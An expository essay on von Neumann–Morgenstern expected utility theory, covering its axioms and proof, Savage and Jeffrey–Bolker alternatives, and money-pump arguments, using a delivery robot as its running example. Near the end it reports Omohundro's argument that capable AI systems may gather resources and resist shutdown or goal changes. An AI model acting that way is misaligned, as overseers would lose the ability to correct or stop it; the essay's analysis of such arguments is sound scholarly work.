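# Von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality and the costs of relaxing it when modelling agents

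## Preferences, lotteries and the parts of an agent model

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) rationality is a standard of consistency for an agent's choices between gambles, where an agent is anything that chooses, whether a person or a machine. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, in the usual modern list), then the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. The axioms don't limit what the agent may want, so a miser and someone who gives everything away can both satisfy them.

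Economists built most of their models of risky choice on this result, and many philosophers treat it as an account of how a rational person ought to choose. People who model artificial agents often start from its conclusion by writing down a utility function and assuming that the agent maximises it. But many goals are hard to describe this way, and a modeller who wants to represent them needs to know what the axioms guarantee.

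### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a final result, described in only as much detail as matters to the agent. For a delivery robot with one parcel, there might be three outcomes: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or the robot loses it. If the robot does not care about the weather, "late in the rain" and "late in the sun" are the same outcome.

The robot can take either of two routes.

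| Route | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Each row is a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the course notes *2534 Lecture 2*, every action with an uncertain result counts as a lottery, even if nobody is gambling on purpose. Their example is a robot that goes to fetch coffee when there may be a 2% or 20% chance that nobody has made any.

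A preference relation records how an agent ranks its options, two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) writes $A \preceq B$ when the agent considers $B$ at least as preferable as $A$. If $A \preceq B$ holds but $B \preceq A$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $B$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. A person who would trade a cup of coffee for a cup of tea, but not the reverse, strictly prefers tea.

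If the robot prefers on time to late, and late to lost, that ranking settles the choice in the table. The main road has the better chance of the best outcome and no chance of the worst, so it is the better choice however large the gaps between the outcomes are. But the ranking doesn't settle the choice between a route that is certain to be late and one with an even chance of on time or lost. That choice depends on how much worse lost is than late, compared with how much better on time is than late.

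A utility function supplies the missing sizes. It assigns a number $u(x)$ to each outcome $x$, and the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers, the expected utility:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, considers whether to buy a five-euro ticket in a draw with 10,000 tickets. The prize is a holiday in Greece with utility 60,000, and losing the five euros has utility −7. The expected utility of buying is $60{,}000 \times 0.0001 - 7 \times 0.9999$, or about −1. If keeping the money has utility 0, the agent should not buy the ticket.

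Averaging utilities is meaningful only if the numbers represent more than the order of the outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second lottery now looks better. Anyone who wants to maximise expected utility must therefore explain what determines the spacing between the numbers.

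### What von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted

Judging a gamble by its average payout was an old idea with a known flaw. In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer described a coin game that pays one écu if the first tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on. The average payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramer, and then Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, proposed averaging the value of the money to the player instead of the money itself, but nobody could say how to measure that value. By the 1930s most economists agreed with Vilfredo Pareto that choices show only how a person ranks the options. If someone picks tea over coffee, they rank tea higher, but on this view no observation could show that they value it twice as much. As Moscati recounts, expected utility had few supporters among economists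 by the early 1940s.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly wanted a theory of economic life as a set of games, in which each person's result depends on what others do and nobody controls all the variables. Reviving numerical utility was a side project. They described their own attitude to utility as "mainly opportunistic" and proposed simply to assume that everyone pursues money. But they also thought that economists had given up on numbers too early, much as someone might have given up on measuring heat when all anyone knew was that one body felt warmer than another. They suggested asking about gambles. Suppose a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that will hold tea or milk, depending on a fair coin toss. If the person takes the coffee, that is a reason to say that the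 step from milk up to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee up to tea. By varying the odds, one can place coffee exactly on a scale from milk to tea. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had seen in 1926 that choices under uncertainty could be used to measure utility, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes von Neumann's method as a simpler version of Ramsey's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the axioms in the 1944 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and promised a proof in a journal. The proof appeared instead as an appendix to the second edition, in 1947. They asked whether they had assumed the averaging rather than derived it, and answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". A VNM utility is therefore a number that reproduces choices between lotteries. Interpreting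 it as an amount of pleasure, or any other feeling, requires a further argument.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem concerns a single draw at known odds, and both simplifications matter to anyone who wants to apply it to a robot. They placed all the events a person might care about at one moment, preferably in the near future, to avoid dealing with preferences between different periods. They also took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that one can equally read them as an agent's degrees of belief.

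### From one gamble to a course of action

A working robot acts repeatedly and has to estimate its odds. To represent this, modellers describe the world as a series of states, such as "at the depot with the parcel", and add a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot at the depot, $T(\text{lost} \mid \text{depot}, \text{shortcut}) = 0.9$. This is the true probability, but the robot relies on a world model, its learned approximation of the transition function, which may be poor. A robot that has driven the shortcut only on dry days might put its chance of arriving on time at 80%.

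A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, for instance "take the main road unless it is closed, in which case take the shortcut". Von Neumann and Morgenstern already thought of a solution to a game similarly, as a set of rules for every situation that might conceivably arise. They insisted on including situations that should never come up among rational players, because chance can produce almost any situation and other players may behave irrationally.

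A history is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as depot, main road, traffic jam, wait, customer's door. Two histories can differ at every step along the way and still end in the same outcome. An agent's next action may also depend on everything that has happened so far. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, in which each action is a function of all the agent's past actions, observations and rewards.

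These pieces connect to the 1944 theory in a simple way. Fix a starting state, a policy $\pi$ and a transition function, and the probability of any history $h$ follows by multiplying along it:

$$P(h \mid \pi) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the policy depends on more than the current state, this probability is also conditioned on the earlier history. A policy is therefore a lottery over histories. Choosing how to behave for a year is formally the same as choosing between two lottery tickets, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to it, provided the agent's preferences over such large lotteries satisfy the axioms.

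### The three-part model

The usual model of an agent now has three parts. The utility function stands for what the agent wants and the transition function for what it expects to follow from its actions. The planner uses both to pick what to do. An ideal planner chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the outcome that history $h$ contains. For the robot this is a matter of working out two averages and taking the road with the higher one. In a game like chess no planner can examine every policy, so real planners approximate, and a program can play better simply by searching further ahead with the same goal and the same rules.

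This division resembles how people ordinarily explain each other's actions, for example by saying that she took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and thought it would rain. The philosopher David Lewis and others proposed in the 1970s that expected utility theory is a formal version of this common sense, with utilities representing desires and probabilities representing beliefs. Moscati considers that reading debatable, partly because it is unclear whether the utility function captures desires at all.

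*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides the agent model into more parts: how the environment produces observations, how the agent interprets them, how it decides, how its actions change the environment, and the utility function. The extra parts matter when the agent sees only some of its surroundings. The robot at the depot knows where it is, so three parts are enough to model it.

### Acting as if, and having the parts inside

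One might use this model to make two different claims. The behavioural claim is that the agent makes the choices a maximiser of $u$ would make. The mechanistic claim is that the agent contains separate representations of $u$ and $T$ and a process that combines them.

The VNM theorem supports only the first. A VNM agent is one whose preferences satisfy the axioms, whatever goes on inside it. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* gives the standard view that expected utility is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and that a rational agent need not use it as a procedure or even have the concept. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberative agents, which hold an internal model of their environment and reason about it, from reactive agents, which have only rules linking conditions to responses. A robot with the single rule "at the depot, take the main road" makes the same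 choice there as a careful planner would, but it contains no transition function.

An agent's behaviour may not determine what its utility function is about. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of a thermostat, which could be described as wanting a certain room temperature, sensor reading or internal state. The last two descriptions fit equally well and are equally simple. The essay also describes Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. An observer could insist that Alice cares only about her own experiences, but intensely dislikes the experience of entering a simulation. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the only reason to prefer the one in which she cares about the real world is that it needs fewer ad hoc assumptions. The theorem can't settle the question, because it assumes the modeller has already chosen the set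 of outcomes.

A robot that turns into the shortcut may prefer losing parcels, it may share its owner's goal but have a bad map, or it may have the right goal and an accurate map but a broken planner. That one choice is consistent with all three explanations. An accurate map would send the misinformed robot back to the main road, but a robot that prefers losing parcels would keep losing them. Someone who only needs to predict the next trip under the same conditions can ignore how the robot works inside, but repairing it or predicting what it will do in a new city requires understanding its goal, map and planner.

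### What the model makes easy

Much of the model's popularity comes from the work it saves. Three numbers, one each for on time, late and lost, are enough to rank the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The owner can load a new map without changing the goal. If the goal stays the same when the menu or the task changes, choices in one setting predict choices in another. In many models the planner can also score a long history one step at a time and add up the scores, so it doesn't have to compare whole histories directly.

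Some goals do not fit this treatment. A goal is holistic if the value it assigns to a whole cannot be calculated by adding up values assigned to the parts. The parts may be the possible outcomes of a lottery or events over time. A dispatcher who accepts any route with less than a 1% chance of loss is judging the lottery as a whole, because how much a possible loss counts depends on its probability. A customer who tolerates one late parcel but cancels after two in a row is judging a history, and a fixed score for today's lateness cannot represent that preference without a record of whether yesterday's parcel was late.

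We can also hope to read an agent's aims off its utility function, and this is perhaps the convenience that matters most to anyone worried about what a capable machine will do. Whether we can do so depends on where the machine's optimisation power lies. Optimisation power is how far a process shifts probability towards outcomes that some goal ranks highly, compared with a baseline without that process. If the robot picked its route by tossing a coin, the parcel would arrive on time 30% of the time and go missing 45% of the time. With a working planner, those figures become 50% and zero. In this example the planner does all the shifting, towards a goal that anyone can inspect, and the transition function only gives the odds. The definition does not guarantee that the work will be divided this way.

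Which of these conveniences rest on the axioms?

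## The four axioms and the utility function they yield

If an agent has one fixed ranking of lotteries that satisfies the axioms, three things follow. One number per outcome is enough to rank every lottery, the agent's owner can change its model of the world without changing its goal, and its choices in one setting predict its choices in another. Scoring a history step by step requires a further assumption, and so does inferring an agent's aims from its utility function. The proof shows why, because each axiom is used at a particular step.

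The notation $p \succeq q$ means that the agent considers lottery $p$ at least as good as $q$, $p \succ q$ that it strictly prefers $p$, and $p \sim q$ that it is indifferent. The mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q$ is the lottery in which the agent plays $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise. If the delivery robot tosses a fair coin to choose between its two routes, the mixture gives 30% on time, 25% late and 45% lost. An outcome such as "late" also counts as a lottery that yields that outcome with certainty.

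### The axioms

For all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$:

- Completeness: $p \succeq q$ or $q \succeq p$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $p \succeq q$ and $q \succeq r$, then $p \succeq r$.
- Continuity: if $p \succ q \succ r$, there are probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \succ \beta p + (1-\beta) r$.
- Independence: for every $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$, $p \succeq q$ if and only if $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succeq \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.

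An agent with complete preferences has a verdict on every pair. Indifference counts as a verdict, but "I can't compare these" does not.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. No assignment of numbers to the three options can reproduce these choices.

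Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the robot prefers on time to late and late to lost, then it must prefer some gamble between on time and lost to certain lateness, and certain lateness to some other gamble between the two. It violates the axiom if it prefers on time to late but would accept certain lateness to avoid any chance of losing the parcel, however small.

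The strict preferences in that axiom are easy to overlook. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but uses a version of continuity that also applies when $q$ ties with $p$. Under that version, some gamble between $p$ and a worse lottery would have to be preferred to $p$ itself, which independence makes impossible. The computer-checked theorem therefore covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The proof in *Measure of Morality* (2025) avoids the problem by stating continuity for strict preferences.

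Under independence, an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. Suppose that on 40% of days a closed bridge makes the parcel late whichever route the robot takes. The main road now gives 30% on time and 70% late, while the shortcut gives 6% on time, 40% late and 54% lost. A robot that preferred the main road before must still prefer it, since the bridge affects both routes equally. The usual defence is that only one branch of a lottery happens. Wine can improve a meal because the diner has both, but a delay on a day when the bridge is closed can't make the shortcut any better on a day when the bridge is open. Li notes that independence is often the most controversial of the axioms.

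*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction, under which an agent is indifferent between a gamble whose prizes are gambles and a single gamble with the same overall odds. The four axioms above don't need this condition because a lottery is defined here by its overall odds. Either way, an agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw doesn't fit the theory unless the modeller includes the suspense in the outcome.

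### The proof

The proof first requires showing that if an agent prefers $p$ to $q$, then among gambles between the two it prefers those with a higher chance of $p$. Let $M = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) q$, with $\alpha > 0$. Since $p \succ q$, independence gives $M \succ q$. Now take a lower chance $\beta < \alpha$. The gamble $\beta p + (1-\beta) q$ is the same as one that yields $M$ with probability $\beta/\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise. Since $q$ is worse than $M$, independence implies that this gamble is also worse than $M$.

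Next, we fix the ends of the scale. If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity let us rank them from a best outcome $b$ to a worst outcome $w$. If the agent is indifferent between $b$ and $w$, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and assigning every outcome the same number represents its preferences. Otherwise, we set $u(b) = 1$ and $u(w) = 0$. For the robot, "on time" gets 1 and "lost" gets 0.

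Now take an outcome $x$ between the two, and let $G(\alpha)$ be the gamble that yields $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and $w$ otherwise. When $\alpha$ is near 1 the agent prefers the gamble to $x$, and when $\alpha$ is near 0 it prefers $x$. By the preliminary result it switches only once as $\alpha$ rises, so there is a single cut-off, $\alpha^*$. Continuity shows that the agent is exactly indifferent there:

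- If $G(\alpha^*)$ were better than $x$, some mixture of $G(\alpha^*)$ with $w$ would still be better than $x$. But that mixture has a chance of $b$ below the cut-off.
- If $G(\alpha^*)$ were worse than $x$, some mixture of $G(\alpha^*)$ with $b$ would still be worse than $x$. But that mixture has a chance of $b$ above the cut-off.

Completeness leaves only $x \sim G(\alpha^*)$, and we define $u(x) = \alpha^*$. We can find this number by offering the robot choices between $x$ and gambles with different odds. Suppose it prefers late for certain to a gamble with a 50% chance of on time and a 50% chance of lost, but prefers the gamble when the chance of on time is 90%. If further choices show that it is indifferent when the chance is 70%, then $u(\text{late}) = 0.7$.

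Independence then allows us to swap each outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The main road gives 50% on time and 50% late. Replace the 50% chance of late with its matching gamble, and it becomes a 35% chance of on time and a 15% chance of lost. The main road is therefore as good as an 85% chance of on time and a 15% chance of lost. The shortcut contains only the best and worst outcomes already, at 10% and 90%. In general, a lottery $L$ that yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ satisfies

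$$L \sim G\Big(\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the expected utility of $L$. Every lottery now matches a gamble between the same two outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever gives the higher chance of $b$, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility. The main road has an expected utility of 0.85 and the shortcut 0.10. A route that is certain to be late has 0.7, and one with an even chance of being on time or lost has 0.5, so the agent prefers the late route. Ranking the outcomes alone could not settle that comparison.

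Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so any two can be compared (completeness) and their ordering has no cycles (transitivity). A small change in the odds changes expected utility only slightly (continuity), and a component that two lotteries share adds the same amount to both (independence). Since the axioms and expected utility are equivalent, anyone who thinks a rational agent may depart from expected utility has to reject at least one axiom.

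The scale can also extend past its original ends. Suppose the owner adds an outcome better than on time, "early", and the robot finds on time exactly as good as an 80% chance of early and a 20% chance of lost. Then $0.8 \times u(\text{early}) = 1$, so $u(\text{early}) = 1.25$. The same method works for an outcome worse than lost, such as hitting a cyclist. If a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of a collision, and otherwise an on-time delivery, is exactly as good as a lost parcel, then $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times u(\text{collision}) = 0$, so $u(\text{collision}) = -999$.

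### Scale and zero point

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends was arbitrary. Suppose that another function $v$ also represents the agent's preferences. Since $x$ is exactly as good as its matching gamble, $v$ must give both the same expected value:

$$v(x) = u(x)\,v(b) + (1-u(x))\,v(w) = \big(v(b)-v(w)\big)\,u(x) + v(w)$$

So $v$ is $u$ multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Every lottery's expected utility changes in the same way, so their order stays the same. If lost is set to −100 and on time to 100, late becomes 40, and the expected utilities are 70 for the main road and −80 for the shortcut.

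Temperature works the same way, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. Likewise, $u(\text{late}) = 0.7$ doesn't mean that late is 70% as good as on time. But the ratio between two gaps is meaningful, because it is the same on either scale. Here, the step from lost to late is 7/3 times the step from late to on time.

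Squaring the robot's utilities would reverse its preference, since late would drop from 0.7 to 0.49, below the expected utility of 0.5 for an even chance of on time or lost. Because the scale is arbitrary, the theorem also gives no way to compare two agents' utilities. A robot whose utilities run from 0 to 1,000 doesn't necessarily care more than one whose utilities run from 0 to 1.

### Beyond lotteries

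Very little of the argument depends on the options being lotteries. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a version for any "mixture space", which is a set of things together with a rule for mixing any two of them in any proportion. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- Mixing $x$ and $y$ with all the weight on $x$ gives $x$.
- Putting weight $\alpha$ on $x$ and the rest on $y$ gives the same result whichever of the two comes first.
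- Mixing $x$ and $y$ with weight $\beta$ on $x$, and then mixing the result with more $y$ so that it has weight $\alpha$, gives a mixture with weight $\alpha\beta$ on $x$.

If preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, then some function $U$ represents them and satisfies $U(\alpha x + (1-\alpha) y) = \alpha U(x) + (1-\alpha) U(y)$. This result doesn't require a best or worst option, and it requires assuming independence only for half-and-half mixtures.

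The result is general, but the function is linear in whatever the modeller chose to mix. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari mixed payoffs instead of probabilities and obtained an agent whose preferences are linear in money but not in probability. We can't determine from mathematics alone which kind of mixing an agent should respect.

### What each axiom secures

- One scale for all goods comes from completeness, transitivity and continuity. It gives an exchange rate between any two goods. If the chance of a lost parcel rises by one percentage point at the expense of late, the robot needs at least 2⅓ points to move from late to on time in compensation.
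- Linearity in probability comes from independence. Turning one percentage point of lost into late is worth 0.007, whether the chance of loss falls from 90% to 89% or from 1% to nothing. If we draw all lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, lotteries that are equally good lie on straight parallel lines.
- It takes all four axioms to predict every choice from a few numbers. With $n$ outcomes, $n-2$ numbers are enough once the ends of the scale are in place. For the robot that is a single number, 0.7, and it settles the choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries.
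- Independence also removes any need to randomise. A mixture scores somewhere between its components, so it can't beat the better one. Tossing a coin between the two routes scores 0.475, well short of the 0.85 for simply taking the main road. Against an opponent who can guess one's move a coin toss may still help, but only because it changes the opponent's behaviour and so changes the odds.
- A goal that stays fixed when the odds change depends on independence too, because late has the same matching gamble in every lottery that contains it. Consider the robot that has driven the shortcut only on dry days. If it expects to be on time 80% of the time and late otherwise, it scores the shortcut at 0.94 and takes it. With an accurate map it scores the same road at 0.10. The utilities of the three outcomes are the same in both calculations.

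### What the theorem leaves open

As the thermostat example showed, the theorem doesn't establish what a goal is about. Whether Maurice violates transitivity depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, his three choices no longer form a cycle. But if modellers can split outcomes this freely, they can make almost any behaviour look consistent, and the axioms predict very little.

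The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asks whether other simple mathematical patterns could describe a capable mind equally well. In the comments, one reader complained that people who praise the axioms never use them to make decisions. Another replied that the axioms constrain the shape of preferences but don't specify how to decide, just as nobody uses the axioms of arithmetic to do their taxes. This reply seems right about procedure, although a third reader fairly pointed out that an agent choosing between known lotteries should still end up with the one that has the highest expected utility.

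Preferences are harder to observe than the theorem suggests. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which sets out to attribute goals and beliefs to a system from its behaviour, notes that the classic theorems assume a theorist who already has access to the agent's preferences. A theorist who watches a robot sees only what it does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives several reasons why choices are an imperfect guide to preferences. An indifferent agent still has to choose, and its choice looks like a preference. Someone who turns down a banana may like bananas but think this one is made of wax. Merely offering a choice can also change what the agent believes. Anyone seriously offered a choice between peace in Syria and a lottery over peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano would learn something surprising about the world from the offer.

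The axioms also apply only to a ranking at one moment, so they don't require the robot to keep the same ranking tomorrow or to carry out a plan it made this morning. If the outcomes are whole histories, the theorem gives each history a number, but that number need not be a sum of rewards for the separate steps.

Finally, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. This is reasonable in a casino, where the odds are known, but a robot that has never driven down a particular road has no such odds, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones it should use.

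### Getting the probabilities from preferences

Once we know an agent's utilities, its own choices can reveal its probabilities. Frank Ramsey worked out the method in 1926. Suppose the robot is indifferent between being late for certain and a deal under which the parcel arrives on time if the bridge is open and disappears if it is closed. The deal is worth the robot's probability that the bridge is open, times 1, plus nothing. Late is worth 0.7. So the robot's probability for an open bridge must be 0.7. In general, if an agent is indifferent between $a$ and "$b$ if $X$, otherwise $c$", its probability for $X$ is

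$$P(X) = \frac{u(a)-u(c)}{u(b)-u(c)}$$

Ramsey showed how to find an agent's utilities without known odds. He looked for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, for instance that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers $b$ to $a$, but doesn't mind whether it gets $b$ if the number is even and $a$ if it is odd, or the reverse. Then it must give the proposition a probability of one half, so the proposition can stand in for a fair coin.

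The statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory along these lines in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, summarise it, the theory starts with possible states of the world, consequences, acts and a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function from states to consequences. "Take the shortcut", for example, might lead to on time if the ground is dry and lost if it is wet. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there are a probability distribution $P$ over states and a utility function $u$ over consequences such that the agent ranks acts by

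$$\sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is the consequence of act $f$ in state $s$. In Savage's system the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to scale and zero point.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever the bridge is closed, the agent's choice between them can't depend on what those consequences are. Another postulate separates beliefs from tastes by requiring that an agent who would rather bet on rain than on a closed bridge for one prize also prefer the bet on rain for any other prize. Savage also assumed that one can divide the states as finely as necessary, which turns comparisons of likelihood into exact probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls some of these axioms conditions "that nobody can seriously regard as requirements of rationality".

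The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker took a different approach in the 1960s, with only one kind of object. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be for them to be true. The main axiom is averaging. In the version that Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision Symposium in honor of Richard Jeffrey*, gave, if $A$ and $B$ can't both be true and the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" falls between them. Someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "one or the other" in the middle. How far it lies towards $A$ depends on how likely each one is:

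$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the remaining conditions as continuity, impartiality and an ordering of the propositions. Impartiality tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally good, and the agent adds to each a third possibility that is better or worse. If the results are still equally good, $A$ and $B$ must be equally likely. In a 1998 talk, Bolker named "doing without impartiality" as one of two philosophical challenges for the theory.

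Under this approach, the utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if the agent performs the act. For the robot, the main road still has a utility of 0.85 and the other route 0.10. But the robot can now also assign a probability to its own choice. If it is 90% sure that it will take the main road, then "I take one of the two routes" has a utility of $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.775$.

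| | What the agent ranks | Source of the probabilities | What it must be able to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNM | Lotteries | The modeller supplies them | Every lottery over the outcomes |
| Savage | Acts | Preferences determine them uniquely | Every function from states to consequences |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Propositions | Preferences determine them only in part | Every proposition that the agent thinks possible |

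### The 2025 case for Jeffrey–Bolker

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue that the last of these approaches suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They say a framework should be rich enough to include every proposition the agent can consider, even those about itself, and austere enough that the agent never has to rank things it thinks impossible.

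Savage's theory fails on both counts. It treats acts and states as separate kinds of thing, so "I take the shortcut" has no probability. It also requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. VNM has a similar problem, because the robot has to rank a 99% chance of arriving on time even if no road in the city offers one. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, propositions about the agent's own acts have probabilities like any others, and the ranking excludes impossible propositions.

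London and Mohseni see another advantage in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework: the agent never needs a final list of outcomes, because any proposition can be split into finer ones. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. "Divide the orange" looks like a loss to each until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni chose the framework because it handles such refinements easily, though they suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework and in VNM.

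One reader of Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's essay objected that Savage's "states" and "acts" are only roles in a formula, so a modeller could stretch them to cover facts about the agent. The reader also suspected that the essay's framework requires more of the agent at the outset, since the agent must rank a whole structure of propositions. Under austerity, a robot that is certain it will take the main road regards taking the shortcut as impossible, so it can no longer rank the two, although much of a planner's work is comparing options it will not take. One of the essay's authors accepts that a strong version of austerity excludes such comparisons, and suggests reading "I should have taken the other road" as a lesson about similar choices in future. That works for a road the robot will meet again, but it doesn't help much with a one-off decision.

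The most serious drawback for a modeller, though, is that Jeffrey–Bolker preferences generally don't determine an agent's probabilities. Suppose two robots are waiting for news of a parcel.

| | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot's probabilities | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| First robot's utilities | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second robot's probabilities | 22.5% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Second robot's utilities | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |

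The second robot is more optimistic and minds lateness less, yet both rank every proposition about the parcel's fate in the same order. For example, both prefer news that the parcel is late to news that it is "on time or lost", which has a utility of 0.3 for the first robot and about 0.56 for the second. In VNM, a single gamble at known odds would distinguish them, because the first robot would swap certain lateness for an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of lost, and the second would not. One author acknowledges in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that making the probabilities unique takes an extra condition, such as utilities without an upper or lower limit, or separate judgements about which propositions are more likely.

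The standard Jeffrey–Bolker theory and Savage's theory also rely on the first two axioms. In the same discussion, the author says that the former assumes complete and consistent preferences, although one could keep its propositions and weaken its axioms. Savage assumes a complete and transitive ranking, so none of the three theorems applies to an agent that can't compare two of its options.

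## Whether capable agents are pushed to satisfy the axioms

The three theorems describe agents whose preferences already satisfy the axioms, so they don't explain why any real agent's preferences would. A popular explanation is that an agent that violates an axiom can be exploited with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. A capable agent would avoid such losses, the argument goes, so its preferences will satisfy the axioms and it will act as if it maximised expected utility.

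The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2007, and people worried about advanced AI have often repeated the argument since. If very capable systems all behave like expected utility maximisers, they may also gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Philosophers, however, have mostly used money pumps to show that violating an axiom is irrational. One can accept that and still doubt that machines will be rational, so the prediction about AI needs extra support.

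### A money pump, trade by trade

Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to Rome. Suppose he has a ticket to Rome and €100, and would pay €1 to exchange any option for one he prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes how a trader could exploit an agent like this, and is the fullest defence of the axioms on these grounds.

| | Maurice gives up | Maurice gets | Money left |
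|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Rome | €100 |
| Trade 1 | Rome | Home | €100 |
| Trade 2 | Home | Mountains | €100 |
| Trade 3 | Mountains and €1 | Rome | €99 |

Maurice likes every trade, but he ends up with the same ticket and €1 less. After 100 rounds he has no money left.

The pump works only under certain assumptions:

- Maurice judges each trade by itself and doesn't look ahead.
- Someone is able and willing to offer him these trades in this order. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz adds that the trader must not know more than the agent does. Otherwise the loss might show only that the agent was badly informed.
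- His preferences stay the same throughout. If he went off Rome after the second trade, he would keep his euro.
- He cares only about the destination and the money. If he enjoys swapping tickets, he got something for his €1.

Maurice can avoid the loss in this version by looking ahead. Suppose he knows that the trader will offer these three trades once and then leave. He can see that if he holds the ticket to the mountains, he will pay €1 to exchange it for Rome. Accepting trade 2 would therefore leave him with Rome minus €1, which he likes less than home. So he accepts trade 1, refuses trade 2, and stays at home without losing any money.

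But as Gustafsson points out, other versions work on agents who do look ahead. Suppose the trader asks for €1 to go away. If Maurice refuses, the trader will offer him the mountains in exchange for Rome, and if he refuses that too, home in exchange for Rome. Maurice reasons backwards from the final offer, which he would accept because he prefers home to Rome. Refusing the mountains would therefore leave him at home, and he prefers the mountains, so he would accept them. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him in the mountains, and he would rather pay €1 and keep Rome. So he pays, although he could have kept Rome for nothing by refusing all three offers.

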